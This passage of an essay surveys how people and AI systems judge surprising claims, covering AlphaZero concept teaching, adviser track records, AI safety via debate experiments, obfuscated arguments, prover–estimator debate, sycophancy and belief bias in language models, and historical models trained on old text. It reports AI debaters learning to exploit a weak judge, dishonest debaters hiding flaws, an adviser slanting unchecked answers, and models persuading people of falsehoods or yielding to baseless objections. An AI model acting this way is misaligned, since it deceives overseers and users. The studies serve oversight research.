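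One win doesn't prove that a particular move was good, and even in this match strange moves were not reliably good. In the fourth game, Lee found an unexpected move. AlphaGo misjudged the position, played several moves that looked like blunders and were, and lost. A spectator who had learned from the second game to admire every odd move would have been wrong about these.

Professional Go players have since changed how they play. For example, they adopted an early corner invasion that teachers had long discouraged. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They reported in 2023 that the quality of play rose after programs surpassed people, and that previously unseen moves became more common and better. The program's estimates are not fully independent evidence, since players who study such programs will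 tend to choose moves the programs rate highly. But professionals could test the new ideas themselves, by using a program to explore what would follow each reply and then trying the move against other people.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) treat move 37 as an example of machine knowledge that people lacked. They looked for similar knowledge in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach what they found to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles.

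The researchers began with positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it chose different moves. In each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with sequences it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a simple pattern in the program's internal activity that was stronger throughout the preferred sequence, and called this pattern a concept. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training an early, weak version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checking whether that version improved on new positions of the same kind. To see whether the concept was new, they checked that they could reconstruct the pattern better from AlphaZero's games than from those of human grandmasters.

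Each grandmaster tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences, then retreated it to the same square. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which would normally be a bad trade. Here it leaves White better, but only because the black pawn has advanced; otherwise White would be losing.

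| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, showed no change on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because the sample was so small. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, the mix of gains, ties and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3. Even then, the gain would be unlikely to be pure chance.

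It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying the solutions may simply have prompted them to look for counterintuitive moves. That habit would raise their scores on these puzzles but hurt them in positions where the natural move is best. The study did not include such positions for comparison, so it did not measure false alarms, where a player wrongly chooses a counterintuitive move. It also scored answers by whether they matched the moves of AlphaZero, the grandmasters' teacher. This is a reasonable standard because AlphaZero plays so much better than any person, though a second program could have checked its moves.

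The grandmasters described the ideas as "clever" and "not natural". AlphaZero's continuation showed them where a plan led, so they could appreciate it even though they had failed to find it. Most people who receive surprising advice from an expert aren't shown where it leads.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

AlphaZero's record justifies trusting its strange chess moves even if nobody can explain them. That record gives little reason to trust it on a medical question, and perhaps not much reason to trust it in a chess position unlike any it has encountered. A track record supports new answers only if the new questions resemble the old ones in whatever made the adviser good at answering them. Experts often become good at a task by finding out when they are wrong, and they can't do that with questions nobody can check.

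Hardy could prove some of Ramanujan's formulas, which was a good reason to believe others, but Ramanujan's formula for counting primes was wrong. Pauling's record in chemistry was as good as anyone's, but he was wrong about quasicrystals.

An adviser's track record, even on similar questions, can mislead if it consists mostly of ordinary answers. Suppose two advisers each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both agree with most specialists on 950 and get 940 of those right.

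| | Right when agreeing with specialists | Right when disagreeing | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 940 of 950 | 10 of 50 | 95% |
| Second adviser | 940 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 98% |

The two advisers look almost equally good overall, but the specialists are usually right when the first adviser contradicts them and usually wrong when the second does. Anyone deciding whether to follow advice that looks wrong should therefore check how the adviser's earlier disagreements turned out. It would also help if advisers could tell which of their own answers were likely to be right, as the experts in SciPredict could but the language models could not.

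Many questions that seem impossible to check can be checked, but the tests are expensive. Somebody who relies on an adviser for hundreds of such answers could pick 50 at random and pay to have them tested. If all 50 proved right, the adviser's error rate on the whole set would probably be below 6%. The adviser must not know which answers will be tested, because one with something to gain could be careful with those and slant the rest. The sample must also include enough of the surprising answers, or it will have the same weakness as the overall scores in the table. If nobody could ever test a question, trusting the adviser's answer means assuming that the question is like the ones that can be tested.

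## AI systems arguing before a judge

An adviser's track record is little help with a question unlike any they have answered before. Debate is meant to give the listener other evidence. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and try to expose each other's mistakes, and the listener acts as judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for the people supervising them.

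### How a debate works

The simplest version has three steps:

1. Both systems see the question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements that support their own answer or attack the other one.
3. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner.

A win for one system is a loss for the other, so training rewards whatever convinces the judge. Irving and colleagues expect this training to favour honesty, but only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while an honest opponent needs to find only one flaw in it.

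*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes an informal game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lies about which it is. The judge sees only the rectangles that the players draw on the photograph and, at the end, one pixel that each player may reveal. The honest player usually wins by making the liar commit to claims about smaller and smaller areas, until a single pixel can expose the lie. If each exchange halved the disputed area, 20 exchanges would reduce a million pixels to one. The judge has very little to check, but she depends on the honest player to lead the argument to the right pixel.

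Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer the researchers assign to it, whether or not the answer is right. The judge can usually ask the consultant questions before deciding. The assigned answer is right about half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would do no better than chance.

### Why the judge matters

Irving and Askell argued that researchers had to test debate on people, because its success depends on how real judges respond to arguments. Debate should help a judge who drops a bias once somebody points it out. But if a judge dismisses every argument against her beliefs, she will reward whichever debater agrees with her, and a system trained on her verdicts will learn to exploit this. Irving and Askell suspected that debate might help judges above a certain level of ability and mislead those below it.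 AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language in 2019, so they suggested experiments with people as the two debaters and the judge.

They also listed conditions for a fair test. The researchers must know the right answer but the judge must not, and the wrong answer has to be plausible. The judge needs some facts she can check, and a full proof must be too long to fit into the debate. The debaters should be practised liars, because otherwise an honest debater might win only because the opponent lies badly.

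The lying side won one of their own informal debates, which was about theoretical computer science. The layperson judging it had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert did not notice. In the next debate, they let the judge ask questions.

Early experiments with reading-comprehension questions gave conflicting results. Debates of one or two turns did not help people answer questions about a short story, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that longer debates did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) summarises the 2023 paper's explanations for the difference. Judges in the 2023 study could not read the story, could question the debaters, and decided when to stop. The debaters could also quote from the story, so some of the benefit may have come from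 giving judges facts they lacked. These experiments do not show whether debate can change the mind of someone who already has an opinion.

### Judges who began with an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims from a set of 121, including one that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued both sides of each debate and also played the consultant. It had reference material to cite, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds.

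Judges with mainstream beliefs improved from 64.2% correct to 71.1% after debates, but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancies. Sceptics improved after both, from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy. The difference between the sceptics' two final scores could be due to chance.

Before hearing any arguments, the sceptics were right about nearly as many claims as the mainstream judges, so their general outlook had hardly affected their answers. This is therefore a weak test of whether debate can overcome a false belief. Rahman and colleagues also used claims about climate change, but with AI judges rather than people.

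*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that participants' general beliefs did affect their answers. The researchers ran five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments that they expected few people to know well. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build one that flies reliably at supersonic speeds. They then chose between two specific statements, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it paid for research into them and concluded that they were not viable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both specific statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each, and participants then chose again.

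The main result comes from 92 debate judges, out of 507 people. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, because 19 of them switched to the right answer and 4 switched to the wrong one. Among the 80 people who talked to a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The 45 debate judges who started with the false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most were still wrong.

The 92 people began below 50%, which left more room for improvement, and a group of that size could score 57.6% by guessing. Another 232 people judged debates in the same way before taking part in group discussions. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, as 58 switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. The combined result is better evidence that debate helps than the result from the 92 alone, although the average gain is smaller.

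Both studies reported enough detail to work out how often people changed their minds in each direction:

| Judges and procedure | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, debate | 43% | 13% | 3.2 |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, consultancy | 42% | 36% | 1.2 |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics, debate | 46% | 17% | 2.7 |
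| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics, consultancy | 49% | 25% | 1.9 |
| Carro and colleagues, 92 judges, debate | 35% | 11% | 3.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, 80 judges, consultancy | 41% | 44% | 0.9 |

Debate did not correct more wrong answers than consultancy did. This is surprising, because people who were wrong always heard someone defend the truth in a debate, but only about half the time in a consultancy. Debate did better overall because far fewer people gave up right answers. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a change of mind. People who change their minds after a debate have some reason to think they have moved towards the truth, and much more reason than people who do so after talking to a consultant.

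Neither team trained its debaters to win, so these experiments do not meet Irving and Askell's condition about practised liars. Claude Opus 4.5 had been trained to be truthful, and Carro and colleagues had to instruct it to keep to its assigned position so that the two sides would not end up agreeing. They cite a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained debaters against a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

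### Confidence, votes and discussion

Judges' confidence after a debate was a useful guide to their accuracy. In a pool of people who had judged debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Raising the cutoff to 85 improved accuracy only to 75% and kept 28% of the verdicts. These people were overconfident, but someone who could ignore the less confident verdicts would still make fewer mistakes. The same cutoff might not work after a consultancy, where average confidence rose from 57 to 73 without any gain in accuracy.

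Carro and colleagues also tested voting by sorting existing answers into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. After the debate, the majority was right in 62.5% of the groups. Giving more weight to confident members raised this to 65.3%, a difference of two groups. The weighted vote was right 86% of the time when most members had started with the true general belief, but only 44% of the time when most had started with the false one. Condorcet's mathematics predicts this pattern.

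Discussing the question in small groups after the debate did not make participants more accurate. Among the 127 people who did so, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion works much better on logic puzzles, where one member can prove the answer to the others. These participants had to remember or guess facts about fusion reactors and exoplanets, and they weren't allowed to look anything up.

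### Unfamiliar claims and implausible ones

Most of the claims in this experiment were unfamiliar rather than implausible. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics because they wanted to test people with weak beliefs, and because strong beliefs often concern questions without an agreed answer. Judges who held the false general belief rated their confidence in their first specific answer at only 61 out of 100 on average.

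A rating of 61 is far from the king of Siam's certainty about ice. If 0 meant a coin toss and 100 meant certainty, 61 would mean being about 80% sure, which leaves the other statement a 20% chance. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of just over 4 would change that person's mind, compared with 999 for a claim with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. Each debate also had one true side and one false side, whereas most implausible claims are false.

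COVID-19 claims are a closer test because people had argued about them for years. Rahman and colleagues found that debate corrected about 62% of wrong answers when judges had little confidence in them, 50% when they had moderate confidence, and 33% when they had strong confidence. If this trend continues, debate will help least with true claims that people are most confident are false.

Some of the answers were also open to dispute. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not ask specialists to check them. They treated the statement that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs as true, and the statement that nobody has achieved this yet as false. Nobody has printed a working heart or kidney for a patient, so a well-informed person might have chosen the "false" statement. These general statements only determined which group a judge belonged to, but a few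 judges may have been put in the wrong group.

### What a single persuasive adviser can do

In the consultancies in Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o persuaded people who had started with the right answer to accept a false one in 51% of 140 sessions. When it argued for the truth to people who had started with a wrong answer, it succeeded in 75% of 83 sessions. People were only about 1.5 times as likely to be persuaded when the consultant was right, so being persuaded was weak evidence that its answer was true. Mainstream judges were misled more often, giving up 60% of the right answers that the consultant opposed.

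Experiments have found that AI can either raise or lower people's belief in conspiracy theories. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo talk with more than 2,000 Americans and argue against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Costello and other colleagues later told GPT-4o to argue for a conspiracy theory with some people and against it with others. It raised belief in the first group about as much as it lowered belief in the second. When they told it to use only accurate information, it was much less effective at promoting the theories. A good opponent in a debate might have a similar effect by pointing out inaccurate claims.

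Real advisers are right more often than these consultants, so deferring to them is sensible, but their mistakes are harder to notice. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and told them that the AI they could question was right most but not all of the time. Participants got 55% of the answers right alone and 71% after questioning the AI. The AI alone had scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

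Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, in effect a one-round debate. Reading the arguments did not clearly improve their overall accuracy, though it made them more accurate on the questions where the AI was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that last comparison in advance.

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues showed 106 freelancers an answer from GPT-4 to each of 48 questions and asked them to spend about 20 minutes checking it online. On average, the freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who finds that three claims in a long answer are true may trust its conclusion more, even though a fourth claim is wrong. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 failed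 on questions where the easiest information to find was misleading, and that this information misled the freelancers too.

A judge who knows which answer the experts or the AI favour may look for confirmation of it. Most experiments avoid this by hiding which answer the AI would give if it were free to choose. But when a debate is about an implausible claim, the judge usually knows which side the experts are on. For example, a judge who heard a debate about whether doctors' hands spread childbed fever would have known what most doctors thought.

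### AI judges

People are slow and expensive, so companies that used debate to train AI systems would probably need weaker AI systems to judge most of the debates. Carro and colleagues tested several language models as judges. The models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the researchers instructed some of them to hold the false general belief but to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

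| AI judge | No instructed belief: before → after debate | Instructed to hold the false belief: before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, but this could be chance, since it amounts to 10 fewer right answers out of 198. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 33 more right answers but was still wrong about four times out of five.

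Telling a model to hold a belief is a poor substitute for a belief it actually holds. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 85.3% without the instruction, so it knew most of the answers. Its low score with the instruction therefore reflects how closely it followed the instruction as well as how it weighed the arguments. Carro and colleagues acknowledge a tension in the instruction, which told the model both to keep a point of view and to be ready to abandon it. Models may simply have balanced these demands differently.

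The instructed models also differed from the people in two ways. Before the debate, 83% of the answers from models with the false belief fitted that belief, while people's specific answers matched their general beliefs 67% of the time. After the debate, people became more confident on average, while the instructed models became less confident, whether or not their accuracy improved. The models' behaviour looks more like struggling to play a role than defending an opinion. A debate may make the role easier to play, because one debater supplies arguments for it. That would fit Claude Sonnet 4's results with a consultant, who argued for only one side. With a consultant, its accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when it had the false belief and fell from 92% to 75% when it had the true one.

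Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges human-like profiles, including views on COVID-19. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without profiles and 70.1% for people. It is hard to see why imitating people with mixed views should make a model more accurate than both the people and a model without a profile. Carro and colleagues found no similar effect.

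Panels of AI judges often agreed for the wrong reasons. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. The lone judges who were right had been slightly more confident than those who were wrong, so lack of confidence does not explain why they gave in more often. Requiring these panels to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%.

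Discussion worked better in panels of seven that mixed different models, where it raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In these panels, judges who were alone or in a small minority gave up a right answer only 11% of the time and corrected a wrong one 28% of the time. Carro and colleagues also gave each member of the mixed panels a different invented background, so they cannot tell whether the models or the backgrounds made the difference.

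### When a critic helps a weaker judge

A debate cannot help much if the debaters know no more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with five pairs of AI models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution and argued for it, another copy of that model responded as a critic, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Neither debater was assigned a position, so the critic could endorse a solution it thought was right. For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions without hearing from a critic.

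The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs. In those pairs, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before, so the critic made the judge better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, not just stricter. Debate had similarly helped people mainly by keeping them from accepting false answers, and less by leading them to true ones.

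Elasky and colleagues think that debate helps under two conditions: the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's points instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three pairs where debate helped and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether one alone would be enough. Nearly all the benefit came from the opening criticism rather than from later rounds of argument.

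The first condition may explain some of Carro and colleagues' results, since the debaters mostly gave Claude Sonnet 4 information it already had. A large gap in ability does not guarantee success either. Google's small model Gemma-3-4b fell from 72% to 48% after reading the debates, even when it had not been told to hold a particular belief, perhaps because it could not tell good arguments from bad. Irving and Askell's suggested threshold would predict such failures in weak judges.

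The second condition is harder to meet for many implausible claims. If a critic says that an input will break a program, a judge can run the program on that input. Semmelweis's colleagues had no similarly quick way to check whether an epidemic had ended by itself.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The photograph game depends on the honest player knowing where the lie is. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people, mainly on simple physics questions with counterintuitive answers, and in 2020 they described how an honest debater can lack that knowledge. A dishonest debater can sometimes build what they called an obfuscated argument, a long argument in which every step looks plausible, although at least one must be false because the conclusion is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to say which step fails.

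Suppose such an argument has 100 steps and one hidden flaw. If the honest debater has to challenge a single step and can only guess, she has a 1% chance of choosing the flawed one. Splitting the argument in half doesn't help, because she doesn't know which half contains the flaw. She could say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. A judge who rejects arguments whenever someone alleges a hidden flaw will therefore reject many true conclusions, but one who accepts every argument in which nobody has found a flaw will accept this one.

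Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a reply in 2025, called prover–estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into steps. The other, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true instead of having to find the flaw. The prover then picks a step and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that step alone.

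In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being correct. If the steps are independent, the argument has only about a 37% chance of being sound (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). This lets the estimator express doubt about the conclusion without locating the mistake. To win, the prover has to show that a particular step deserves a higher probability, which is difficult if the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either.

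The method has trouble with sound arguments that depend on many steps. An honest prover may know that all 100 steps are true, but the judge would have to tell a 99% probability from 100% on a single step, and few judges could do that reliably. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the argument is stable, meaning small changes in the probabilities of its steps do not change the conclusion much. An argument supported by several independent lines of evidence can meet this condition, but a long proof in which every line has to be right does not.

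An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), addressed a different weakness in the original theory of debate. The theory assumed that the honest debater could carry out an exponential number of steps, which soon becomes impossible as problems grow. The researchers designed debates that an honest system can win with a manageable amount of computing, even against a dishonest system that uses exponentially more. These are mathematical results about idealised judges, and they do not show that a person who finds the true answer absurd would follow the argument to the end.

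## Tests of language models, including models trained only on old text

Like the Plymouth students, language models judge an argument partly by whether its conclusion is believable. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind tested models on syllogisms, simple inferences and the Wason card puzzle, and found that the models, like people, reasoned more accurately when the logical answer was also believable. In 2024 Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues reported that the larger models in Google's PaLM 2 family solved syllogisms better than people did, but still made some of the same mistakes.

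In 2025 Leonardo Bertolazzi, Sandro Pezzelle and Raffaella Bernardi looked for the cause of belief bias inside the models. As in AlphaZero, a concept can correspond to a pattern in a model's internal activity. The patterns for "valid" and "plausible" were similar, and models in which they were more similar showed more belief bias. When the researchers strengthened the plausibility pattern, the models' verdicts on validity changed. This suggests that plausibility affects how strong an argument seems more than how strict the criterion for accepting it is. Trippas and colleagues could not separate these two explanations in people.

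The organisers of a 2026 competition at SemEval, a workshop on language technology, ranked systems on their accuracy with syllogisms and on how much believability affected that accuracy. But syllogisms are probably too easy for models that can write research-level proofs. In 2025, Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev set a harder test by altering problems from recent mathematics competitions so that the statement to be proved was false but plausible. GPT-5, the best model they tested, gave a "proof" of the false statement 29% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a model that "proves" false theorems this often is not checking the argument separately from the claim.

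### Misconceptions, beliefs and objections

The best-known test of whether models repeat popular errors is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. It has 817 questions that many people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model at the time answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models tended to do worse because they were better at imitating what people write. In 2025 Alex Turner and colleagues showed that simple rules could get 79.6% of the multiple-choice version right without seeing the questions.

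TruthfulQA also rewards almost the opposite of recognising an implausible truth. Most of its questions concern popular misconceptions that reference books correct, so a model can do well by giving the answer in the reference books. In 1930, a model that did this would have rejected continental drift.

Mirac Suzgun and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. Some of the questions asked whether a statement was true. On average, models released from May 2024 onwards correctly judged 91.1% of true statements and 91.5% of false ones, compared with 84.8% and 71.5% for older models. If we count every wrong answer about a false statement as an acceptance, d′ rose from about 1.6 to 2.7. The criterion moved from −0.23 to almost zero, so the newer models no longer tended to accept statements too readily. However, the statements were familiar facts and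 altered versions of them, not claims that the models had reason to doubt.

The models had more trouble with users' false beliefs. If a user writes that she believes a false statement and asks whether she believes it, the correct answer is yes. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true but only 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. When a third person held the false belief, newer models were right 95% of the time. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge. However, a model that handles other people's false beliefs can draw that distinction in at least some cases. Its developers may have trained it to correct users' mistakes, and it may do so even when nobody asked.

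Models can also abandon correct answers too easily. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic responded to models' correct answers by saying they didn't think the answer was right and asking whether the model was sure. Claude 1.3, an early model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. That year Philippe Laban and colleagues challenged ten models' answers on classification tasks. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and all ten became less accurate. If users are as likely to object to a right answer as to a wrong one, an objection without a reason has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the model's confidence in its answer.

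When an objection contains an argument, a good judge should sometimes yield to it. Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025) gave three models rebuttals to their answers on mathematical and medical questions. In 43.5% of cases the model moved to a right answer, and in 14.7% it moved to a wrong one. These are shares of all cases, so they depend on how many answers were wrong to begin with, and they don't show how well the models separated good rebuttals from bad ones. Rebuttals with a citation were the most likely to move models from right answers to wrong ones. This is worrying for anyone who wants a model to judge unorthodox papers, since those papers usually include citations.

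In the same year, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models tended to keep an answer when they could see that they had given it, but gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. Yaniv's human subjects had given such advice too little weight.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer of scientific papers should not be swayed by an author's confidence or by its own expectations. Gaurav Sahu, Hugo Larochelle and colleagues (2025) had language models review about 2,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The models' accept-or-reject verdicts were 81.8% accurate, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The models were good at checking facts and covering the literature, but struggled to assess new methods and theoretical contributions.

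"Accurate" here means that the verdict matched the conference's decision, so an AI reviewer scores lower for accepting a paper that the conference wrongly rejected. The score therefore can't show that AI reviewers are better than people at spotting good unorthodox work, and training reviewers to raise it will teach them to repeat the conference's mistakes.

In 2025, Fengqing Jiang and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers make the opposite error of accepting false claims that sound plausible. They had an AI system write convincing papers with fabricated results. The reviewers often gave these papers scores high enough for acceptance, sometimes after pointing out problems that should have led to rejection.

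Neither study varied how implausible a paper's conclusion was while keeping the rest the same, as Mahoney and Emerson did with human reviewers. That experiment would be much easier with models. A researcher could pair the same method section with opposite results and show both versions to a model thousands of times, without earlier versions affecting its later answers.

Automated tests of discoveries also produce false alarms. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines programs that search for simpler descriptions of physical systems. One standard test, called closure, checks whether the simplified description can predict its own future. A description that replaces every state of the system with zero passes perfectly, because zero is always followed by zero, but it contains no information about the system. It passed on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems. Also requiring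 the description to preserve quantities chosen in advance fixed this. In a set of constructed cases, the two tests together accepted all 24 genuine simplifications and none of 72 empty ones. When a program had to estimate the simplifications itself, they accepted only 17 of 24. Studies of AI reviewers would benefit from reporting both hits and false alarms, as this paper does by giving acceptance rates for genuine and empty candidates.

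### Models that know how the story ended

The cases of Wegener, Semmelweis and Shechtman are poor tests of an AI judge because every large modern model has been trained on many accounts of how they ended. If a model now judges that Wegener was right, that can't show it would have recognised this in 1912.

One way round this is to disguise the case. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also reports a small experiment in which an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) compared two explanations. It had to say which one reinterpreted the existing concepts. The model saw each case 12 times with its real names, 12 times with the names replaced, and 12 times with the names replaced and the statistics removed as well:

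| Case | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Guessing would give 50%. The paper concludes that the model behaved as though it was recalling the answers rather than judging the explanations. The model could still identify relativity in disguised form because it recognised the formula even with different letters.

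The last pair of cases makes me doubt that memory explains all of this. They were constructed as controls, so the model had presumably not read how they turned out, yet replacing the names hurt its accuracy there even more than on quasicrystals. Readers also use names to understand what a quantity is. A physicist who had never heard of Shechtman would find it harder to choose between two explanations if "crystal" and "symmetry" were replaced with arbitrary labels. Five cases are also very few, however many times the model answers each one. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, uses a related method, rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's vocabulary. It has the same problem, because the model can remember the answer if the disguise is light, but a heavier disguise may remove information it needs.

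Another approach is to instruct a modern model to behave as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) warns that this does not reliably remove what the model learned later, especially when the later knowledge is connected to the question only through cause and effect. For example, a model playing a geologist of 1912 might avoid the words "plate tectonics" but still rate Wegener's fossil evidence as more persuasive than a geologist of the time would have.

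Researchers can also test a model on results newer than the model itself, as SciPredict did. This works for ordinary experiments, but implausible truths can take decades to be accepted, and by then the model will be obsolete. The remaining option is to train a model only on text written before the claim was accepted.

### Models trained only on old text

A historical language model is trained only on text written before a chosen date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on English text from 1700 to 1913, almost all of it from books in Harvard's library. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a larger model trained on books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one model on text from before 1900 and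 another on text from before 1905.

The text is hard to date because a library catalogue may give the wrong year, and an old book may carry a modern introduction or footnotes. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notices. Levine and colleagues trained a program to flag documents with anachronistic phrases. They also avoided the newest software for turning scanned pages into text, because it sometimes inserted modern facts.

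Later information still got into the models. Talkie can reproduce some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to an error in handling periodicals. The catalogue date for a journal or series may be the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for a text from before 1913. This error is particularly bad for tests of scientific judgement, because later scientists would have used long-running journals to report which claims proved correct.

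Modern knowledge can also leak in after the main training, when developers teach the model to answer questions. Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to grade Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. The training examples for Hla's pre-1900 model included answers freely written by modern models. Luo and colleagues were stricter, building each of TypewriterLM's example answers from a passage written before 1914 and allowing only words from that passage plus a short list of common ones such as "the" and "must".

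Researchers measure leakage in two ways. The first is to calculate how probable short descriptions of historical events are under a model, using a measure closely related to perplexity. Both teams found that the descriptions became less probable around the cutoff and remained so afterwards, while Luo and colleagues found no such drop for an ordinary modern model. But an average over hundreds of events can't reveal a few leaked documents, and descriptions of later events would probably be less probable under a model trained on old text anyway because the language changed.

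The second way is to ask about events directly. Luo and colleagues used 1,744 events from between 1700 and 2025. A modern model judged whether each answer contained correct information beyond what was in the question:

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Events before cutoff recalled | Events after cutoff recalled | School science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% | 36.7% |
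| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% | 43.3% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% | 55.8% |

The last column gives scores on an easy multiple-choice science test that Luo and colleagues ran on the versions without question-answering training. Guessing would score about 25%, and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 77.4%.

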